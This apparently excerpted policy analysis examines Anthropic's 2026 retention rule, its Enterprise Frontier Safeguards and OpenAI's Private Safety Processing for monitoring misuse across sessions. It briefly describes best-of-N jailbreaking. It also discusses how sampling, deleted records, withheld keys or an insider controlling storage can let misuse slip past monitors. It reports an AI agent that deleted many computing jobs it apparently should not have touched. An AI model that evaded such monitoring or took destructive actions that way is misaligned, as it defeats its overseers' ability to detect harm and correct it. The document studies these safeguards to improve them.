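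Anthropic justified the rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. Its examples included the espionage and extortion campaigns of 2025 and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same request until the model answers one. Best-of-N jailbreaking is probably the weakest example, because a provider might need only a tally of blocked requests, or embeddings like those Sun and colleagues stored, to notice the repetition.

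Under the June rule, Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. Reviewers used software that stopped them from copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic published a technical white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, on the threats to the stored data and the controls against them.

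By July Anthropic had loosened some of these promises. The revised page allowed human review through "a controlled access path" and gave flagged content as one example of when this might happen. It no longer mentioned the block on copying. The June version let Anthropic keep text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, but under the July version an automated flag was enough. A customer's lawyer would probably read the July version as a weaker commitment, though Anthropic may have meant both versions to describe the same practice.

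### Who held the records

The rule applied on every platform, but Anthropic didn't hold all the data.

| Where the customer used Claude | Who handled the stored text | How a ZDR customer turned storage on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly | Anthropic | For one workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | For one workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | In its AWS settings |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform (Google managed) | Google | In its Google Cloud settings |
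| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as data processor | In a separate Azure subscription |

On Bedrock, AWS runs the automated analysis of Fable traffic, and AWS employees may review what the classifiers flag. If a customer allows Bedrock to process requests in several regions, AWS stores each request in the region that handled it, which may not be where the customer wanted its data.

Anthropic had argued that it needed to correlate data across time and accounts. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, only the cloud company could correlate this data, and only for its own customers. So even under the strictest version of the rule, no one could track a group that split its work among several sellers.

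### How customers responded

An early copy of Anthropic's page on the rule, which circulated as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Later versions omit the endorsements. In September Stripe also endorsed the replacement, saying it would be able to use covered models while keeping the logs in its own AWS environment.

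Other organisations refused to use the models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined Fable 5, but it gives no number. It names only the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning on puzzles they haven't seen before. The foundation declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. Those questions lose their value if they leak, so the foundation had reason not to let Anthropic keep a copy, even one it promised not to train on.

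Businesses had similar fears about their intellectual property. In lebovic's Hacker News thread about the rule, one commenter pointed out that a coding agent's traffic can include a company's entire codebase. The commenter also distrusted Anthropic's promise at launch to delete data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and the July rewording did little to ease that distrust.

In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, Satya Nadella and Alex Karp, warned companies that AI developers could absorb their proprietary knowledge. Forlini quotes Nadella saying that customers "pay for intelligence twice", once with money and again with what they reveal. Both men run companies that would benefit if businesses relied less on AI developers. Their warning was about those developers in general and was not limited to Anthropic's rule.

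The objections Anthropic heard in its consultation were more practical. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. A business could object to who keeps and reads the record while accepting that a record should exist.

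It is hard to tell how much revenue the rule cost Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz mentions Fable 5's "relatively low adoption rate" without giving a figure or a reason. Anthropic also had to withdraw the models on 12 June because of US government action. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) reports that it restored them on 1 July with the storage rule still in force. Any recovery after 1 September would be just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic introduced a 75% price cut that day for reusing text Claude had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

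### What Anthropic conceded in August

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios reported that the company saw the rule as a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The company still called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

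Anthropic's most direct evidence that retention had a benefit concerned stolen accounts and API keys. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic had seen attackers use these credentials against the customer's own systems and data, and had caught several of the attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

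This is better evidence than Anthropic's accounts of the 2025 campaigns, because here the company says the wider view was decisive. But it doesn't show that the June rule was responsible for the detections. By 15 July, customers had been able to use the covered models for less than three weeks in total. Most of the attacks Anthropic caught were probably in traffic it already stored under its ordinary terms.

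Stored text also lets a company look for misuse after its safeguards fail, as an incident in the risk report shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for about 133 million exchanges with contractors who give feedback on its models, and stopped the system from recording flags. When Anthropic discovered the mistake, it ran a new check over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It couldn't have done this if it had deleted the text, and a 30-day log would have covered only about one of the eleven months.

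In another incident, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it had no monitoring record of the agent. Both incidents involved Anthropic's own operations, not ZDR customers, but a customer whose agent went wrong would have the same difficulty if nobody had kept a record.

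Anthropic also acknowledged that restricting ZDR and closing other ways of getting unmonitored access to its models could make stealing the models' weights comparatively more attractive.

### From OpenAI's offer to a temporary exemption

On 19 August, five days after the risk report appeared, OpenAI made clear that it wouldn't follow Anthropic. It reaffirmed that approved businesses could use its most capable models under ZDR, and previewed Private Safety Processing, its own system for finding patterns across requests. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers and planned a technical paper for September, but ZDR access to its models was already available.

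The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required 30 days of records in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026) objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that where a mandatory copy is kept and whether it exists "are two different questions".

On 1 September Anthropic confirmed the plan, under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and said eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. The exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude can agree terms to extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock the exemption runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again store all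 Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

EFS entered public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Two days later Pogorelec reported that it was available on every major platform except Microsoft Foundry, where support was "coming soon". By early December, Anthropic was calling its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from "EFS ZDR", in which "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic.

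Thirty days of storage is still the default for covered models, and a business that doesn't qualify for the exemption or EFS has to accept it. Anthropic gave up applying the rule to the customers who objected most and had the most bargaining power, so headlines saying it had dropped the storage requirement went too far.

### What went unmonitored

Customers could use Fable under the original rule for about 65 days, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 July to the end of August. The exemption had lasted 83 days when the EFS beta opened, and on Bedrock it could last four months. Eligible customers may therefore use Fable under ZDR for longer than the rule applied to them.

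During this time Anthropic lost the text it would need to search past sessions or run an improved classifier over old requests. It still had real-time classifiers, which apply to all traffic. It probably also kept classifier results, as it does under ordinary ZDR agreements. If those results include a score for every request, Anthropic could still have caught some patterns of misuse.

Limiting the exemption to internal applications reduced the risk, since the users were mostly employees of companies that Anthropic had approved. But the limit did little about stolen keys or agents that exceed their instructions, and detecting stolen-key attacks was the clearest benefit of cross-request monitoring in the risk report. The exemption also applied to Fable 5.2, which was newer than the models that had prompted the rule and had become a covered model two weeks before the EFS beta opened.

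Anthropic hasn't reported any serious misuse by an exempt customer. That is weak reassurance, because the missing records would have been one of the main ways to find such misuse.

### Did competition defeat the rule or improve it?

The dates could suggest that Anthropic weakened a safety measure because of competition. On 14 August it called storage essential, and 18 days later it offered an exemption to many of the customers the rule was aimed at. The attacks had not changed in that time, but OpenAI had publicly declined to follow Anthropic, which was the business risk Anthropic had just identified.

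However, Anthropic probably didn't design EFS in response to OpenAI. It says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies, which would have been very hard in the 13 days after OpenAI's post. Customers' complaints since June are a better explanation. OpenAI also agreed that some risks appear only over several interactions, so the two companies disagreed more about who should hold the data than about whether to monitor across sessions.

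Whether the new design is better for safety depends partly on what customers do if they refuse storage. Suppose 100 organisations with ZDR want to use Fable, and each has one misuser. Of these organisations, 30 accept storage under the June rule and 80 accept it under EFS. Suppose also that monitoring catches 61% of misusers in both cases, as in the earlier worked example, and that a rival's ZDR service catches none. These illustrative figures give the following numbers of misusers who escape detection while using a frontier model.

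| What organisations that refuse do | June rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Use an older, weaker model | 12 | 31 |
| Use an equally strong rival model under ZDR | 82 | 51 |

The June rule does better if the organisations that refuse it settle for a weaker model, because fewer misusers then have access to frontier capabilities. If they can switch to an equally strong model elsewhere, EFS does better because it keeps more of them under some monitoring. Customers could switch to OpenAI in August 2026, which is a point in favour of EFS. Assuming that both approaches detect misuse equally well may overrate EFS, since the customer investigates the alerts instead of Anthropic.

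This argument supports the replacement but not the gap in monitoring before it, since Anthropic could have kept the June rule until EFS was available. Competition is the most likely reason it didn't, although the company may also have wanted to relieve customers who had been shut out since June. So competition seems to have caused the loss of several months of monitoring, while the better design came mainly from customers' objections.

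### Whether a common rule would have helped

If every leading provider had required storage for models this capable, a customer that refused would have had to use an older or open-weight model. The June rule does better in that situation, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to grant an exemption before EFS was ready.

Under a common rule, many law firms would still have asked to hold the records themselves, because their duty to clients doesn't depend on what OpenAI offers. If the rule had allowed only providers to store the records, regulated businesses might have gone without the best models or put more effort into self-hosting. A better common rule would require providers to be able to detect patterns of misuse across sessions, without specifying who stores the text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems could both qualify if they work.

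No regulator seems to have proposed such a rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing severe risks, has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors, where the company could naturally propose one. If providers agreed on storage terms among themselves, they might face scrutiny from competition authorities, since they would be removing an option that customers value. A government could set the requirement without that problem, but the requirement would need to cover cloud companies as well as developers, and it still couldn't reach copies of open-weight models that people already have.

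## Monitoring records that the customer holds

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) can both leave the monitoring record in the customer's cloud storage. The provider's software reads the record to look for patterns, but the provider's staff can't read it. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert and investigates.

The systems differ in how much traffic they record and what the provider learns from an alert. These differences matter most when the customer is careless or is the one misusing the AI.

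### How OpenAI's system handles a request

OpenAI began rolling PSP out to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective is an AI consultancy, and its article summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer using ZDR with PSP, a request goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers screen the request and the response, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
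2. The system selects some interactions to record. It takes those that a safety classifier refers, and others that a sampling policy picks.
3. It encrypts each selected prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure.
4. The record expires after 30 days. The customer has to make sure that its own clean-up rules don't delete it sooner.
5. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy of the text.
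6. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
7. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

The software has to decrypt the records to examine them. According to Convective, once a customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. The review software presumably needs the customer's key as well, at least while it is working. The text is then briefly readable inside OpenAI's software, as it was when the model answered the request.

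It is less clear whether the customer can open a record without OpenAI. If each record needs both keys, the customer could be storing a month of its own traffic that it can't read. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts with "information available in their own systems", which could mean these records or separate logs. A company that keeps no readable copy of its own would struggle to investigate an alert. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that PSP detects misuse but isn't a forensic record for the business, and that OpenAI hasn't presented it as one.

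To find related interactions, OpenAI needs an index that links them by something such as account, safety identifier or time. With an index of embeddings, OpenAI would find more connections but also preserve more of what people asked. OpenAI doesn't list the index's contents in its data documentation, so a customer should ask what the index contains before assuming that OpenAI keeps nothing of substance.

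### Private Retention, where OpenAI stores the records

OpenAI's other version, Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"), keeps customer content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff don't review the content unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. OpenAI doesn't describe this arrangement as ZDR.

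OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and impose Private Retention instead, as long as it notifies the customer in writing first. Private Retention doesn't require a link to severe risk, unlike Safety Retention, the exception that lets OpenAI's staff read flagged content. Private Retention is available for only three text interfaces, while ZDR also covers image generation, embeddings and speech transcription.

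In August OpenAI described a version in which customers would control the keys to records on its servers, and its staff would have no copy of the keys. In its later data documentation, OpenAI calls the logs encrypted but doesn't say who controls the keys. If only the customer can unlock the records, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out a legally required review, which is the exception to its promise that staff won't read them. If OpenAI can unlock them, that promise depends on its policy as well as on encryption.

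Where the records are stored also affects what a court can obtain. An order like the one in the New York Times case could require OpenAI to preserve Private Retention logs past their normal deletion date. Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI would have only its index and the alerts to preserve. But someone suing the customer could request the records it holds, which wouldn't exist under ordinary ZDR.

### How Anthropic's system works

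EFS monitors a rolling window of traffic, adding new requests as they arrive and dropping the oldest. Anthropic didn't specify the window's length when it announced EFS in September, but 30 days seems likely because that is the default storage period for covered models. Anthropic also didn't mention sampling, so EFS appears to record all of a customer's traffic to these models.

Automated systems search the window for signs of stolen or leaked credentials and for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When they find a threatening pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from their company's cloud storage or through an API and send it to the software that gathers alerts from the company's other systems. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec, so an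 investigator has to look up the conversations separately.

Anthropic offers customers three optional protections: storage in their own cloud account, encryption under their own keys, and fully automated review. A company that wants the full privacy benefit has to check that it has turned on all three. Turning on customer-managed keys, for example, doesn't necessarily move the records to the company's own account or rule out human review.

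The customer sets the access rules and can log every access to the data. After the text reaches the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy, and they don't use the data to train models or classifiers. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. These costs are probably small for a company that sends short questions and larger for one whose coding agents repeatedly send long files.

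Which company runs the monitoring depends on where the customer buys Claude. According to Pogorelec, AWS runs it on Amazon Bedrock and Google runs it for Google-managed deployments, and in each case the data stays within that company's cloud environment. Anthropic presumably runs it on the platforms it operates itself.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers from 23 November. However, Anthropic asks organisations to apply so that it can confirm their eligibility, and says that applying doesn't guarantee access (*Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*). Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the supported platforms, but AWS still describes customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage as planned. AWS may not have updated its documentation, or the beta may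 have reached only some of its customers.

### The two companies' designs compared

The table describes the full version of EFS, with all three protections turned on.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic recorded | Flagged interactions and a sample | Flagged content and a sample | Apparently all traffic in a rolling window |
| Who holds the records | Customer | OpenAI | Customer |
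| Who holds the keys | Customer-managed keys available; OpenAI also has a key | Not specified in OpenAI's data documentation | Customer |
| Who sees alerts | Customer sees full alerts; OpenAI sees category and severity | Same | Customer receives Safety Cases |
| Whether the provider can act | Yes, on the category and severity | Yes, on the category and severity | Not spelled out in Anthropic's announcement |
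| Availability | Phased rollout since 22 September 2026 | For customers OpenAI moves or approves | Public beta since 23 November 2026, for eligible organisations |

The last entry for EFS under provider action needs explanation. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR, and these systems probably cover EFS customers too. But Anthropic hasn't said in its announcement whether it also learns that a Safety Case exists, or what it would do if a customer took no action.

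In August, Gogia said the companies disagreed over how much original text the provider needs besides its signals. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved close to OpenAI's position. It may have gone further, since it describes sending flags to the customer but doesn't mention keeping a copy.

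### What a sample can miss

OpenAI's decision to record only some interactions protects privacy, but it can break up a pattern. Suppose a misuser splits a task into ten steps, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, as in the earlier example of the exceptions to ZDR. If OpenAI also records a random share s of unflagged requests, each step enters the record with probability

0.02 + 0.98s.

OpenAI gives no sampling rate in its data documentation, so the rates in this table are illustrative.

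| Share of unflagged requests sampled | Steps recorded, on average | Chance of recording at least two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.1 | 99% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

At a 1% sampling rate, PSP would rarely have two parts of a short task to compare. The monitor might still detect a single suspicious step, but it would then be working much like a single-request classifier.

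A sample works much better against someone who sends hundreds of requests. Suppose the monitor reading the records is about as good as the specially trained classifier that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, which had a δ of about 1.0. A 10% sample of 400 misuse requests contains about 40. With false alarms limited to one per 10,000 harmless accounts, the monitor would catch the misuser with probability Φ(√40 − 3.72), or more than 99%. With a 1% sample, which contains about four requests, the probability drops to about 4%. Both figures are probably too high because real accounts differ in their normal behaviour, but detection still depends heavily on the sampling rate.

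OpenAI could make a small sample more useful by recording more from accounts whose running scores are rising, or by selecting whole sessions so that the steps in each stay together. It could also keep scores from requests it doesn't record. OpenAI has reason not to publish the exact rules, because someone misusing its models could plan around them, but it could give customers or outside testers a rough sampling rate.

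EFS doesn't appear to have this problem, since it records the whole window. But the customer has to store every prompt and response, including the harmless ones that OpenAI's system would mostly leave out. A hospital might reasonably prefer OpenAI's approach even if it catches fewer misusers. Both systems, like any 30-day log, hold only part of a task that someone spreads over several months.

### An alert about a stolen key

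Suppose a thief steals an API key from the insurance company and uses it for two weeks to prepare an attack on a manufacturer. Under PSP, a classifier refers one request and the sampling policy selects several more. OpenAI's software encrypts them and places them in the insurer's storage. The automated review connects them and raises an alert. OpenAI learns that the alert concerns, say, high-severity cyber misuse, and the insurer gets the full alert.

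The insurer can investigate by checking which key the thief used and asking the team that owns it whether anyone was working on the manufacturer's network. If nobody was, the insurer can cancel the key within minutes. OpenAI also uses the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, so it can act if the alert arrives on a Saturday night and nobody at the insurer reads it until Monday. But OpenAI may have to restrict the whole account if it can't tell the thief's requests from those of the insurer's employees.

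EFS should be particularly strong in this case. It looks specifically for signs of stolen credentials. The rolling window contains the insurer's usual work as well as the thief's requests, so a sudden change from insurance claims to network intrusion would stand out even if the thief sent few requests. The Safety Case goes to the insurer, whose staff know which employees were on holiday and can read the stored conversations and compare them with login records.

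Both systems leave it mostly to the insurer to warn the intended victim. The thief's prompts may identify the manufacturer, but neither provider's staff can read them. Anthropic could warn targets of the 2025 espionage campaign because it could investigate what the attackers had done. An insurer might not realise that it should warn anyone, or its lawyers might advise it to say nothing until they have assessed its liability. The providers could reduce this problem by requiring customers, as a condition of use, to notify likely victims promptly.

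A stolen cloud credential is more dangerous than a stolen model key because it may also give the thief access to the storage account. The thief could then tamper with the monitoring records and possibly read months of other confidential material. The customer should therefore separate permission to use the model from permission to manage the monitoring data.

### An insider who controls the storage

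Now suppose the misuser is a cloud administrator at the insurer who plans to steal customer records. The administrator can manage the storage account, including its deletion rules and the permission that lets the provider's software read the data. An alert about the administrator could even be stored in a folder they control.

Under PSP, such a person can't remove everything. OpenAI keeps an index, so its software could detect that a record is missing. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert directly, so if the insurer's copy disappears, OpenAI still knows that something happened and can contact someone else at the company. But records that go missing before an alert can make the pattern harder to detect, and OpenAI can't recreate text it never kept.

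EFS depends more on how the insurer sets it up. Its audit log can show who opened or changed the data, provided the administrator can't also alter the log. If the security team receives Safety Cases through the API, it has another way to learn of the problem and doesn't have to wait for them to appear in the storage account. If one person controls the storage, the log and the alerts, the system gives very little protection against that person.

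Banks already expect some employees to abuse their access, so they have ways to protect these records. They can put the records in an account run by a separate team, use storage that prevents early deletion, and send alerts to at least two places. Smaller companies may have only one person who understands the cloud account. For them, a limited signal to the provider is a useful backup, even though it gives the provider a little more information.

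### Deleted records and withdrawn keys

A customer can also damage the record accidentally. An engineer might shorten the storage period to save money, or replace an encryption key and forget to give the monitor access to the new one. The provider needs to distinguish such mistakes from attempts to hide misuse, but it usually can't do so from the missing data alone.

Once a customer withdraws its key, the provider's software can't examine the stored history, so it can't run new tests on older requests. Alerts already issued still exist. If the customer keeps using the model, the provider has to go back to screening requests individually, perhaps with a running score.

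A sensible rule would allow a short period to repair a fault, then stop access to the most capable models until monitoring resumed. The provider could require a much faster response if the fault followed a severe alert. OpenAI sets technical and operational requirements for PSP customers, but it doesn't explain in its data documentation how long they can use a model after failing to meet them. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary ZDR exemption, but that doesn't establish how it handles a missing key under EFS itself.

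The customer should remain free to withdraw its key permanently, because otherwise it would not meaningfully control the data. But a customer that does so should lose access to any model for which the provider considers cross-session monitoring necessary.

### False alarms, ignored alerts and appeals

Most alerts a customer receives could be false even if the monitor works well. In the earlier worked example, the test raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless users, and ten people per million are misusers. An insurer with 5,000 users would receive an average of 0.5 false alarms and 0.03 correct ones each time the provider ran that test. If the provider ran it monthly, that would average one false alarm every two months and one correct alarm about every 33 months.

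The security team would therefore investigate about 16 false alarms for every correct one. That is manageable if each takes ten minutes, but people who have found nothing wrong for two years may stop looking carefully. But the insurer knows its employees better than the provider does, so it can often explain a strange request quickly. A false alarm also exposes less information if only the insurer's own cleared staff read the conversation.

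Anthropic relies heavily on this arrangement, and says that once a flag reaches the customer, "their people take it from there". In its announcement, it doesn't set a deadline for reviewing a Safety Case or require the customer to report the result. A correct alert could go unread if the customer has too few security staff, or be read and ignored if the customer fears embarrassment.

This affects the earlier comparison, in which 80 organisations accepted EFS and 30 accepted the June storage rule. If organisations that refuse can use an equally capable rival, EFS still stops more misusers as long as its customers act on more than 37.5% of correct alerts. This assumes Anthropic would have acted on every correct alert under the June rule.

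Under OpenAI's design, the company can restrict access when a customer doesn't respond, using the category and severity without reading the text. But its staff may have to judge an ambiguous case from a short label. "Cyber, high severity" could apply to a criminal or to a security company testing a client's network with permission.

If OpenAI makes a mistake, the customer can appeal by sharing relevant information. Leaving that choice to the customer protects privacy, but some customers may have no practical way to appeal. A law firm might be able to clear itself only by showing OpenAI a privileged document, which it can't do without its client's permission. The firm could offer a redacted version or a statement from its security chief, but OpenAI would have to decide how much to trust that evidence. An independent reviewer with a duty of confidentiality could help, although the firm would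 still need permission to involve one.

The arrangement works worst when the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company that passes vetting receives the full alert and learns that it has been detected. It can tell OpenAI that the work was legitimate and decline to share the text. OpenAI can suspend the company or impose Safety Retention on its later requests. With EFS, Anthropic could consider a similar response only after learning about the alert.

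### Misuse spread over several customers

When customers hold the monitoring records, the evidence of misuse is divided among them. If a group steals keys from an insurer, a bank, a hospital and a law firm, each company can investigate its own part of the attack but can't see the other three. This weakens detection just as splitting requests among unlinked accounts did in the worked example.

OpenAI mentions misusers who coordinate across accounts as a reason for PSP. Its automated systems might be able to compare records from several customers without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the "related interactions" that PSP examines can belong to different customers. Such comparisons would make the system harder to sell to a bank that wants its data kept entirely separate from everyone else's.

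The category and severity of each alert aren't enough to fill this gap. OpenAI might notice that four customers received a cyber alert in the same week, but many unrelated customers could receive one too. It needs something that links the alerts, such as a shared network address, a common target or similar wording. A network address might be available without any prompts, but the target and wording come from the prompts themselves, so sharing them with OpenAI, even in coded form, would reveal some of what each customer's users had asked.

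Anthropic faces the same problem, and the division between clouds makes it worse, because Anthropic has no obvious way to compare the records that AWS and Google monitor with records from its own platform. A shared system that matched coded features of serious attacks could help. But it would also create a sensitive database, and a provider would have to explain why the entries didn't count as retained customer data.

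Anthropic is also working to support outside products that are built on its models and serve eligible customers. If one of these products raises an alert about a client's employee, the only record may be with the software company that makes the product, which may not know the employee as the client does. Their contract needs to establish who investigates, because otherwise each could reasonably expect the other to do it.

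### Whether "zero retention" still describes this

ZDR with PSP and the full version of EFS can still count as zero data retention under the providers' definition, because the provider doesn't store the customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's index and each provider's alerts are records, but they don't contain the full text. The companies also keep their promises not to train on the data or let their staff read it.

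The name "zero retention" is wrong if it means that no copy exists, as many people would understand it. A copy may exist for 30 days, and the provider's software can read it. The customer keeps this copy in its own storage, or as Convective puts it, "The retention moved into a bucket you own." The copy can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit.

MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, criticises EFS on similar grounds. It prefers the phrase "zero data custody" and objects that Anthropic keeps "a standing read permission". The second phrase fairly describes the access that Anthropic's software has, but it could wrongly suggest that Anthropic's employees may browse the records. On Bedrock, AWS's systems hold the permission instead.

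Gogia observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time without remembering something. In his view, ZDR moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer rather than removing it. That may suit a large bank, which has a security team and probably already keeps its own records. But a ten-person company might have chosen ZDR partly to avoid having to protect another collection of sensitive text.

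Large customers have reacted more favourably. Wells Fargo praised the division of work in EFS: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Pogorelec that keeping control of data without giving up safety was critical to wider adoption. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a banking-security group spent months with Anthropic deciding who would hold the data and keys, and when a person could look at the data.

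Anthropic published many of these endorsements in September, before the beta began. They show that EFS addresses several objections to the June rule, but they can't show that it detects attacks. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is more cautious about OpenAI's system. She told CBINEWS that this kind of monitoring could make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, but advised companies to check the details against their own legal duties.

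"Customer-held retention" would be a more precise name, because a buyer could tell from it that a record exists and who is responsible for it. Anthropic's distinction between "Legacy ZDR" and "EFS ZDR" is somewhat more precise, but only someone who already knows what EFS does would understand it. OpenAI's "Private Retention" is clearer, at least in indicating that OpenAI retains something.

### What outsiders can check

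A customer can check some of these promises itself. It can inspect its storage account to see which records arrive and when they expire, and its audit logs can show when the provider's software used a key or opened a record. If a supposedly automated monitor read the same conversation fifty times in an afternoon, the customer could ask why. But the logs don't show what the software did with the text after reading it.

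Gogia thinks the architecture is feasible and that verification is the hard part. Remote attestation could help by proving which software gets access to the records, provided that someone outside the company can inspect that software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised customers such proof when announcing these systems. Tetali also lists trust boundaries among the challenges of such designs.

In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details of PSP weren't public. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, which it cites in its data documentation. Outsiders can look for flaws in a design once it is explained, but they would also need to test the running system to learn how well it protects data or finds misuse.

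OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations that study or test AI models, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their work could be valuable here if it includes PSP, but a general assessment of OpenAI's monitoring wouldn't necessarily test what happens when a customer holds the records or ignores an alert.

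The companies' announcements also give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or typical delay before an alert. Those numbers matter more than a count of alerts, which could rise because the monitor improved or because it flagged more innocent people. For EFS, Anthropic would also need to know how often customers investigated a Safety Case and what they found. It could collect those results without collecting the conversations.

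A customer and provider could test the monitor by agreeing to let a security team run a harmless simulation of an attack over several sessions, without telling the people who handle alerts. They could then measure whether the monitor detected the attack, how long detection took, and whether anyone responded. Even if the monitor caught all ten attacks in a set of independent trials, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Larger trials, with some attacks split between customers and some run by a person who controls the storage, would show much more clearly where the monitoring fails.
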